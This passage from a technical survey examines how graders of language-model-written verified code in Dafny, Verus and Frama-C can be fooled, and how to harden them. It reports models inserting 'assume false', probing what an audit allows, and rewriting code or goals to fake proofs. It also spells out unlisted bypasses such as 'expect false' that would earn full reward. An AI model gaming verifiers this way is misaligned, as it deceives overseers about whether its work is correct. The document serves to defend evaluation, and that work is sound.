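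*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) includes an early check for shortcuts. The team removed the assertions and loop invariants from 782 verified Dafny programs and asked models to put back enough of them for Dafny to accept each program. An attempt succeeds if the program verifies, every `requires` and `ensures` clause survives, and the model uses neither `assume false` nor `{:verify false}`, an attribute that tells Dafny to skip a declaration. It's unclear whether those are the only two shortcuts the check rejects, because a later team that followed the same protocol describes them as examples of vacuous proofs.

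*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a program and its proof, then revises them for up to 20 rounds in response to errors. A text search rejects `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `assume` and `{:extern}`. After Dafny verifies the file, a second language model looks for tricks that fixed rules miss, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true.

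AxDafny's contract comparison requires the original clauses but lets the model add new ones, since helper methods need contracts too. On its own, this test would also let a model add `requires n == 10` to the square root's contract and return 3. Breen and colleagues' separate acceptance rule forbids changes to the supplied specification, and the second model might also detect the added clause.

Strelbytska and colleagues reject any construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, unless it was already in the task. Their examples include importing `admit`, which makes Verus accept the current goal, under the name `shh`, and hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro. A search for calls to `admit()` would miss the renamed import. They also require the executable code to stay the same, so a newly inserted panic should count as a forbidden edit even though no rule mentions panics.

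| Construct | Loughridge and colleagues (Dafny) | Di and colleagues (Verus) | Breen and colleagues (Dafny) | Strelbytska and colleagues (Verus) | Ma and colleagues (mainly Dafny and Nagini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed contract | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Unchecked assumption | rejects `assume false` | rejects new ones | rejects `assume` | rejects new ones | rejects new ones |
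| Axiom or admitted proof | no mention | rejects new ones | rejects `{:axiom}` | rejects new ones | rejects new ones |
| Code the verifier takes on trust | no mention | rejects new `external_body` | rejects `{:extern}` | rejects new `external_body` | rejects new ones |
| Verification switched off | rejects `{:verify false}` | no mention | rejects `{:verify false}` | no mention | rejects new cases |
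| Dafny's `expect` | no mention | does not apply | no mention | does not apply | no mention |
| Panic or exception | no mention | no mention | no mention | no mention | no mention |
| Exit call | no mention | no mention | no mention | no mention | no mention |

"No mention" doesn't mean that a grader would accept the construct. In several cases the verifier catches it first. Verus rejects reachable panics by default, and it rejects a call to Rust's `exit` unless someone has supplied a specification for it. Nagini reports an exception that the contract doesn't declare, and a model that added the exception to the contract would fail Ma and colleagues' comparison of contracts. A Dafny program would normally need an external method to exit the process, and two of the three Dafny graders reject external methods.

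That leaves `expect`, which needs no outside code. Of the ways to stop covered so far, it is the most likely to get past both a verifier and a bypass scan.

### How Ma and colleagues score a program

Ma and colleagues describe their grader in the most detail and use it for training as well as testing. In their code-generation task, the model receives a fixed specification and writes the program and its proof. It has 20 turns in which it can run the verifier, run the program, check itself for tampering, or submit. Training raised their largest model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on unseen DafnyBench tasks, and from 56.3% to 100% on a set of Nagini tasks based on changes to real Python projects.

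Their audit compares specifications and scans for constructs that bypass the proof. The comparison extracts the contracts, signatures and type declarations from the submission and requires them to match the originals. It works on parsed clauses, so a model may reformat the text or reorder independent clauses, but it may not weaken a postcondition or add a precondition. The scan ignores comments and text strings, and it allows bypasses that the task's author put there. For that reason, Ma and colleagues dropped seven DafnyBench programs from the code-generation task. Even with their bodies removed, those programs contained a construct that would have let Dafny accept them without a proof.

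The score of a submission is:

s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V

A is 1 if the audit fails because of a changed specification, and P is 1 if the proof check fails. V is 1 if the program verifies and passes the whole audit. Each is 0 if its condition isn't met.

Ω, the obligation ratio, gives partial credit between 0 and 1. The grader sorts proof obligations into postconditions, preconditions at calls, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. For each category c it fixes the number of obligations, N_c, before the model starts, and then counts the failures, e_c, in the submission:

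r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

Ω is the weighted average of r_c over the categories that the task uses. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the other two 0.25. If a task has two postcondition obligations and one safety obligation, and a program fails only one postcondition, Ω is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. Because N_c is fixed, a model can't raise its score by adding trivial invariants and proving them.

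Partial credit makes a large difference to training. When trained with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else, the same model reached only 71.0% on the DafnyBench code-generation tasks. Under this scheme, when every attempt at a task fails, a nearly finished proof gets the same reward as a hopeless one.

The constants put the outcomes in this order:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
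| Verified, and the audit passes | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Proof check fails | −2 or less |

Now take the Dafny method `Isqrt` whose body is `expect false`. Dafny reports no failed obligations, so Ω is 1. The contract is intact, so A is 0. The rest depends on whether the bypass scan recognises `expect`:

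- If it doesn't, P is 0 and V is 1, and the score is 1 + 2 = 3.
- If it does, P is 1 and V is 0, and the score is 1 − 3 = −2.

A correct square root method also scores 3, so if the scan misses the statement, training gives the same reward to a method that never returns as to one that always returns the right answer.

Whether the scan catches a halt can have a large effect on training. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, eight for the largest model, and measures how many standard deviations each score lies from the group's average. Suppose seven attempts prove nothing and score 0, while the eighth halts. If the scan misses the halt, that attempt lies roughly 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and training makes everything the model wrote in it more likely. If the scan catches the halt, the attempt lies equally far below the average. An undetected halt gains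 the most on tasks that the model can't solve honestly, because on easy tasks the other attempts also score 3.

### Two programs that Dafny accepted and the audit rejected

In one recorded episode, the task was to restore the loop invariants of a method that removes odd numbers from an array. The model made four submissions:

| Submission | Dafny | Audit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the `for` loop as a `while` loop | fails | rejects | 1 − 1 = 0 |
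| Restored the loop, but left out one invariant | fails | accepts | 0.6 |
| Sent an essentially empty file | verifies | rejects | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 |
| Restored the loop and added the missing invariant | verifies | accepts | 1 + 2 = 3 |

(The first has an Ω of 1 although it fails, because its errors were in an invariant that the model had added, which isn't one of the fixed obligations.)

Dafny accepted the empty file because it contained nothing to prove. The model probably sent the file by mistake, since it had correctly identified the missing invariant just before. A grader that relied on Dafny alone would have given the empty file full marks.

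The other episode, from early in a training run, looks more deliberate. The task included a method `q` that takes x and y, with y − x greater than 2, and must return a whole number z such that x < z² < y. No such z exists for x = 4 and y = 8, because none of 5, 6 and 7 is a square. A second method, `strange`, had the postcondition 1 = 2. The original author wrote the pair to show that if a method has an impossible postcondition, code that calls it can be used to prove anything. `strange` can prove 1 = 2 by calling `q(4, 8)`.

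The task gave `q` without a body and asked only for the body of `strange`, but the model wrote both. It used `assume false` as the body of `q`, with a comment that `q` couldn't satisfy its postcondition. Dafny verified the file. The audit rejected the assumption and detected that the model had omitted another method's declaration, so the score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

In the next turn the model tried to work out what the audit would allow. It reasoned that the rules covered `assume false` but perhaps not `assume` with another condition, and drafted a version that assumed x < z² < y. It also noted that such an assumption is generally unsound. The turn hit its length limit, so the model never submitted that version.

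The model never mentions `expect` in the published excerpts, but the statement would fit the gap it was looking for. The body of `q` could be:

```dafny
z := 0;
expect x < z * z < y;
```

Dafny would verify this, and every call would halt. No body that returns can meet the contract for x = 4 and y = 8, so a sound proof of `q` requires a body that doesn't return for those inputs. Benchmarks with impossible contracts therefore reward the wrong skill, which is writing code that avoids returning a result.

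### The limits of a list

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their specification comparison has a known original to match, while their bypass scan relies on a list of constructs for the language. They call this list "a claim about a language rather than about a program", and the scan can miss any bypass construct that the list omits.

They also report that audit failures fell to near zero on DafnyBench during the largest model's training, and to 0.4% of submissions on the Nagini code-generation tasks. They conclude that the model stopped trying these shortcuts once they were no longer rewarded. That is reasonable for the constructs on the list. But a model that had switched to an unlisted construct would also stop failing the audit, and its verification rate would go up. The score doesn't depend on running the generated program, so it wouldn't reveal the switch. There is no sign that this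 happened, but a falling failure rate can't rule it out.

Two features of the training setup make a gap easier to find. An episode keeps its best submission, so a rejected shortcut carries no penalty if a better attempt follows, as the episode with the empty file shows. The model can also run the audit before it submits, and the audit identifies any offending clause. Both features help a model fix honest mistakes, but they also let a model that is looking for a shortcut test constructs one at a time and lose little except turns.

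### What happened when AxDafny's programs ran

Running a program can reveal a halt that a scan has missed. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications. AxDafny produced verified solutions for 75 of the 100 easy problems, 52 of the 100 medium ones and 14 of the 50 hard ones. The team then compiled the easy and medium solutions to Python and ran them on the competition's original tests:

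| | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Verified solutions | 75 | 52 |
| Passed the tests | 32 | 6 |
| Exceeded the time limit | 39 | 44 |
| Exceeded the memory limit | 4 | 2 |

Of the 127 verified solutions, 89 (70%) failed, all because they exceeded a time or memory limit. Breen and colleagues give two reasons. The specifications don't constrain speed, so the model can use a slow algorithm that is easier to verify. Dafny's versions of sets and maps also run slowly in Python.

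The tests recorded no crashes or wrong answers, which is mild evidence that AxDafny did not often halt programs to get past Dafny. A failed `expect` would normally end the program with an error, so if AxDafny had often used `expect false`, some of these solutions should have crashed at once. An early exit with code 0 would have left the answer missing.

But a solution that times out may never reach the statement that would have halted it. For example, it could search slowly for an answer before using `expect` to check the postcondition, as the square root that guesses 5 does. A timeout also doesn't show whether a program is slow or would run forever, and AxDafny's text search doesn't reject `decreases *`, which waives Dafny's termination proof. The 38 solutions that passed returned correct answers on the test inputs but could still halt on others. Searching the 141 verified solutions for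 `expect` would answer part of the question directly, but Breen and colleagues don't report such a search.

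## Grading verified code so that stopping does not count as success

Suppose a grader sets the square root's contract and a language model writes the body in Dafny. Two of the earlier cheats still verify against the unchanged contract. One is `expect false`, which halts on every call, and the other tries 5 as the answer and halts if it is wrong. A grader can defend against them by requiring a return in the specification, scanning for halting constructs, probing reachability, and running the compiled program.

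### A specification that demands a return

If the contract forbids stopping without returning a result, the verifier checks this for every permitted input and the grader needs no extra checks. In SPARK, the task's author writes `Always_Terminates` and leaves out `Exceptional_Cases` and `Program_Exit`. In Frama-C, the contract needs `exits \false` and `terminates \true`. In Verus, the `allow_panic` option must stay off.

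The author should write out the termination clause, because a default can depend on the submission. According to AdaCore, GNATprove generates a missing termination contract from the procedure's body, which here is the model's own code. The grader should fix the verifier's command line along with the contract, because options can also change what is checked. WP, the part of Frama-C that proves contracts, has an option that makes it check loop measures only when the function is required to terminate. Frama-C's *WP manual* notes that any measure then passes in a function marked `terminates \false`.

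This makes honest solutions harder to write, because they must now include proofs of termination and of the absence of overflow. The author also has to know which inputs allow a result.

This defence misses anything the verifier assumes without proof, such as a condition in SPARK's `pragma Assume`. Dafny has no clause that forbids halting, so both Dafny bodies pass.

### Scanning the parsed program

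A bypass scan can look for halting constructs as well as unproved assumptions. For Dafny, these include `expect`, its assignment form `:- expect`, and external methods. The scan should work on the parsed program, after the compiler has resolved names and expanded macros. A text search for `expect` would reject code over a harmless comment, and a search for `exit` would miss an exit call imported under another name. Walking the parsed code is fast. The postcondition check that Vempaty and colleagues built this way takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

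The scan also has to cover the whole submission, since a helper can do the halting:

```dafny
method Require(b: bool)
  ensures b
{
  expect b;
}

method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r := 5;
  Require(r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1));
}
```

The body of `Isqrt` contains only an assignment and an ordinary call, but it halts on the same inputs as before.

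Foreign functions are harder to check, because the scan can't read their code. An external method in Dafny can have a Dafny body, but according to the Dafny manual, the verifier may use that body for reasoning while the compiler leaves it out, so a scan of the body would examine code that never runs. The simplest rule is to reject every foreign function that the task didn't supply.

A grader that allows only listed constructs rejects anything the list's author forgot, which a list of forbidden constructs would let through. For the square root, the permitted list could contain local variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if`, `while`, `return`, assertions, loop invariants, and calls to other routines in the submission that follow the same rules. This list would also exclude any new way to halt that Dafny's developers add later. But it excludes harmless constructs that nobody thought of too,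 and a list that suits a square root is far too short for a program that reads files.

A grader can also restrict where code comes from. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates Python programs into Dafny and then proves them. Each line of the translation must have a tag that either quotes the Python line it came from or marks it as new. The system rejects untagged code. While the model searches for a proof, the system freezes the precondition, the goal and the Dafny lines whose tags quote Python.

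When Lahiri let an agent work without these restrictions for comparison, it produced proofs for 98% of the correct programs and also for 98% of the programs known to be wrong. In 57% of the unsound proofs the agent had rewritten the code, and in 35% it had restated the goal with its own library functions. Only 8% relied on an explicit assumption, so a scan for assumptions would have missed most of them. One drawback of the restrictions is that they keep some translations from reaching the proof stage. Lahiri's checks stopped 9 by GPT-5.6-Sol and 257 by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, but those counts don't separate attempts to cheat from clumsy output.

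Some tasks already contain halting constructs or assumptions. Di and colleagues therefore list the assumption keywords in both the supplied and the submitted Verus program and reject only additions. Merely counting keywords would miss a model that deletes a supplied `expect` and writes a new one inside `Isqrt`. It is safer to lock the supplied text, insert the model's body into it, and scan only the body. Even then, if the task supplies `Require`, the model can call `Require(false)`, so the grader has to decide both whether a supplied halting helper may exist and which routines may call it.

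If `expect` is on the forbidden list, or missing from the permitted one, the scan rejects both dishonest bodies. It also rejects the correct loop that uses `expect` in place of a loop invariant, even though that `expect` never halts the program.

### Reachability probes

A reachability probe checks whether a program can return, so the grader doesn't need to know how the program stops. The grader replaces the postcondition with `false` and runs the verifier again. No run that returns can satisfy `false`, so if verification succeeds, then according to the verifier no run returns, and the grader rejects the submission.

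The probe catches the body with `expect false` because Dafny assumes `false` after that statement and can then prove `false`. It does not catch the body that guesses 5. After that body's `expect`, Dafny assumes that 25 ≤ n < 36. Some values of n satisfy this, so Dafny can't prove `false`.

With the added precondition n = 7, however, Dafny can prove `false`, because n = 7 contradicts 25 ≤ n, and the grader rejects the body. A restricted probe can also cover a whole range. With the precondition n ≥ 36, it shows that the body halts on infinitely many inputs, which no test could do. But the probe succeeds only if the body halts on every input in the range. A probe restricted to n < 100 would miss this body, which returns on 11 of those inputs.

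Lahiri uses a restricted probe for a different purpose, as part of showing that a program is wrong. The system adds a suspected bad input as a precondition and proves that the result violates the specification. That proof would be worthless if no run returned on that input, so the system also requires verification to fail when the postcondition is `false`.

Several details decide whether a probe means anything:

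- **The probe must be part of the body's own proof.** If a separate method calls `Isqrt` and then asserts `false`, Dafny relies on the contract of `Isqrt` and never looks at the `expect`.
- **A recursive solution needs its original contract.** If the grader changes the contract to `ensures false`, the verifier may assume `false` after each recursive call. If the grader adds `requires n == 7`, a recursive call with a smaller n breaks the precondition. Assuming n = 7 at the start of the body and claiming `false` before each return avoids both problems.
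- **The probe must fail for the right reason.** A syntax error or a time-out also makes verification fail, but neither shows that a run can return. The grader should check that the unproved claim is the `false` it inserted.
- **The task itself may be at fault.** If the precondition contradicts itself, or the postcondition is impossible for the chosen input, the probe succeeds for every body that verifies. Running it on a known good solution first reveals this.

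*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probe with Kani. The KaPilot system uses language models to write Kani contracts for existing unsafe Rust functions. When Kani accepts a contract, KaPilot adds a postcondition that is always `false` and runs Kani again. It treats the contract as non-vacuous only if the second run fails.

In KaPilot, the model writes contracts for fixed code, so the probe looks for contradictory preconditions such as `requires(false)`. A grader of generated code instead checks the model's code against a fixed contract. The same mechanism applies, but KaPilot's results don't show how often it catches function bodies that halt, and Kani already reports a reachable panic as an error.

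The results show that passing a probe guarantees little about the rest of a specification. Kani accepted the contracts that KaPilot, using GPT-5, generated for 48 of 54 functions that also had expert-written contracts. Two reviewers, working separately, both judged 28 of the 48 good and 16 bad, meaning incomplete or vacuous. They disagreed about the other four.

Other systems use similar checks on what language models write. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses a vacuity probe to rule out inferred contracts whose preconditions nothing can satisfy. In formalised mathematics, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict each other. The check was a response to a formalised theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. Two of the theorem's hypotheses could not both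 be true, although a translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language had looked faithful.

A grader can also use Kani to check directly that a call can return, by writing `kani::cover!(n == 7)` on the line after a call to `isqrt(n)`. Kani's *Verification results* explains that the status SATISFIED means Kani found a run that reaches that line with n = 7. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove `false`, and Kani can turn the run into a unit test (Kani, 2023). But Kani's *Cover statement* says that an unsatisfied cover check doesn't make verification fail by default. Kani's sample summary reports that 0 of 1 cover properties were satisfied and then that verification succeeded, so a grader that reads only the last line would miss the unsatisfied check.

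### Built-in checks in Dafny and Frama-C

Dafny's `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` option checks for similar problems without changing the postcondition. To prove a goal, Dafny uses a solver to search for a state in which the known facts are true and the goal is false. If none exists, the solver can return a list of statements that conflict. Dafny warns when the goal isn't on that list, because the facts then contradict each other without it.

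Like the plain probe, the option catches `expect false` but needs a precondition such as n = 7 to catch the guess of 5. It can also miss a contradiction, because the solver's list may include a goal that the proof didn't need. The `{:contradiction}` attribute silences the warning for an assertion in an intentional proof by contradiction, so a grader should reject new uses of it.

Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, measured how turning on the warnings affected verification of four Dafny code bases. Total verification time rose by between 20% and 73%, mostly because of a few very hard proofs, and the median proof took about as long as before. Some proofs also became less reliable. When Tomb and Joshi verified two of the code bases five times with random variations, failures rose from 18 to 85 in one and from 13 to 42 in the other. A grader should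 therefore decide whether a program verifies in an ordinary run and use a separate run for the warnings, or it will reject some legitimate proofs.

On one code base, Tomb and Joshi compared Dafny's check with smoke testing in Boogie, Dafny's intermediate language. A smoke test tries to prove `false` at many points in a program. If it succeeds at a point, that point is unreachable or the facts there are contradictory. Smoke testing needed 3.5 times as much solver work as Dafny's check and produced 2,897 warnings, compared with 78. A grader that probes only the return points avoids most of the extra warnings.

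Frama-C has its own smoke tests, which are off by default. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson et al., 2024) demonstrates them on a function that must return 0 but calls `exit` and then returns 42. WP proves the contract, but the smoke test flags the return statement as dead code. Reproducing the example in Frama-C 29 requires turning off the termination and exit clauses that Frama-C now generates, so this function would normally fail verification even without the smoke test.

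If the solver runs out of time on a smoke test, Frama-C reports the test as "Passed", although the point being tested may still be unreachable. The default limit is two seconds. When a program has no contradictions, the solver often uses all of that time on every test, because the statement it has to prove is false.

Blanchard and colleagues report on a smart-card virtual machine with over 7,000 lines of C. Its 2,350 smoke tests added about 20 minutes (roughly 8%) to a proof that took over four hours. The tests raised 37 alarms, all of which the developers could justify as intentional dead code. Six of the alarms needed an external solver, which found only one of them when the limit was one second. Raising the limit to ten seconds found no more.

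Developers can silence an intended alarm by writing `assert \false` at the dead point, which WP then has to prove. Someone submitting dishonest code can silence the alarm the same way, because after a call to `exit`, WP can prove `\false` from the contract of `exit`. The grader has to reject such assertions in submitted code or insert its own claim of `false` at the return.

### Compiling and running

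A run gives direct evidence that a program returns on a particular input. The harness must keep the check out of the process that runs the submission, because code in that process can end it before the check happens. For a square root compiled to Python, a small script, `call_isqrt.py`, can read n from the command line, call `isqrt(n)` and print the result. The harness runs the script as a separate process and checks the number itself:

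```python
import subprocess
import sys

def passes(n):
    try:
        run = subprocess.run(
            [sys.executable, "call_isqrt.py", str(n)],
            capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10)
        r = int(run.stdout)
    except (subprocess.TimeoutExpired, ValueError):
        return False
    return r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
```

If the submission panics, raises an exception or exits, the script prints nothing. Python can't convert an empty string to a number, so `passes` returns `False`. It ignores the exit code, so a body that calls `exit(0)` or `os._exit(0)` also fails. Each input runs in its own process, so a halt on one doesn't prevent the harness from trying the rest.

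The submission receives n but not the expected answer. It could still compute the correct root, print it and exit without returning, but a larger program that called it would then stop. A list of permitted calls that omits `print` and exit calls rules out such a submission.

The harness should record time-outs separately from halts, since a program that times out may just be slow. It should also account for programs that never run. Dafny accepted 9,731 of the LiveCodeBench programs that Vempaty and colleagues generated, but 283 of them never reached the tests because 209 failed to compile to Python and 74 didn't fit the test harness. The compilation failures should count against the submission, but the harness mismatches may be a problem with the grader.

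A harness also needs a correct way to judge results. Two comparisons are enough for the square root. For more complicated postconditions, a grader can use Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark that Vempaty and colleagues describe. Post2Exe compiles the postcondition into a program and tries it on known right and wrong answers. A postcondition that accepts a wrong answer is too weak to judge a submission.

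Running the code exposes `expect false` on the first input. The body that guesses 5 halts on 89 of the 100 inputs from 0 to 99, so a few random inputs would probably expose it.

### A halt on one rare input

Now take an honest square root, with its loop and invariant, and add this line at the start:

```dafny
expect n != 271828;
```

The correct root of 271,828 is 521, but the method halts instead of returning it. On every other input it returns the right answer.

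The plain probe can't expose this body because almost every run returns. The probe for n = 7 can't expose it either. All 100 tests from 0 to 99 pass. If the harness tried 1,000 different random inputs below one million, it would have a 0.1% chance of including the bad one. Restricting the probe to n = 271,828 would expose the body, but only a grader who already suspected that number would try it.

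Requiring a proof that no run halts exposes the problem without having to guess the input that triggers it. SPARK and Verus require such a proof when the body uses `raise` or `panic!`. A Dafny grader can add this requirement by copying the submission, replacing each `expect` with `assert` and each `:- expect` with `:- assert`, and verifying the copy. Dafny must then prove that n is never 271,828, and the proof fails because the contract permits every natural number.

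Here is how the defences treat each body, along with the correct loop that uses `expect` instead of an invariant:

| Defence | `expect false` | Guess 5 | Halt at 271,828 | Correct loop, no invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny contract alone | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Scan that forbids `expect` | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Probe with postcondition `false` | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
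| The same probe with n = 7 | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Run on n from 0 to 99 | 100 halts | 89 halts | no halts | no halts |
| `assert` in place of `expect` | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The scan and the replacement by `assert` give the same answers here, but they differ on an `expect` whose condition is always true. If an honest author writes `expect r <= n` after a loop that guarantees it, the scan rejects the program, while the replacement accepts it as long as Dafny can prove the condition. The scan is still useful for constructs that the replacement doesn't change, such as new external methods and `decreases *`. Neither method detects memory or stack exhaustion, which can only be observed by running the program.

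### When legitimate code may halt

The method in the last column of the table is rejected even though it always returns the right answer, because its author hasn't proved that it does. That is reasonable for a benchmark of verified code, where the task was to supply the proof.

Checks on foreign code are harder to grade. The `CheckedRandom` wrapper from earlier calls an external `Random` and uses `expect` to halt if the result isn't below n. Dafny can't prove that condition, since `Random` has no postcondition, and deleting the check would make the program less safe. A grader that forbids every unproved `expect` would push programmers towards trusting the foreign function instead.

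If the task's author supplies the wrapper and locks it, the model can call it without writing any `expect` of its own. If the model has to write the wrapper, the grader can prove a weaker claim, which is that the wrapper halts only when the foreign function misbehaves:

1. In a copy of the program, give `Random` the postcondition that it is supposed to satisfy, r < n.
2. Replace the wrapper's `expect` with `assert` and verify the copy.
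3. Run restricted probes on the copy, in case the added postcondition is impossible for some inputs.

`CheckedRandom` passes the second step. A wrapper containing `expect false` fails it, because there is no reason to halt when `Random` behaves correctly. The third step catches the wrapper's earlier problem with n = 0, where no result is possible. The added postcondition is `false` there, so the `assert` passes vacuously, but the probe for n = 0 succeeds, which shows that the wrapper can't return.

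Legitimate programs also trigger the other checks. Tomb and Joshi found 31 warnings from intentional proofs by contradiction across their four code bases, and nine from run-time tests of facts that a proof had already guaranteed. The checks in *Beyond LLM Judge* are deliberately strict because their developers would rather flag a correct statement than miss a wrong one. That choice suits a system in which flagged statements get another review.

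In automatic training, a false alarm can train a model to avoid correct code. Under the scoring rule of Ma and colleagues, a correct program that failed the proof check because of a harmless `expect` would score worse than no submission. A grader could reserve that penalty for stronger evidence, such as a successful probe or an observed halt on an input that requires a result. If the scan only finds an unlisted construct, the grader can withhold the verification bonus and ask for another attempt.
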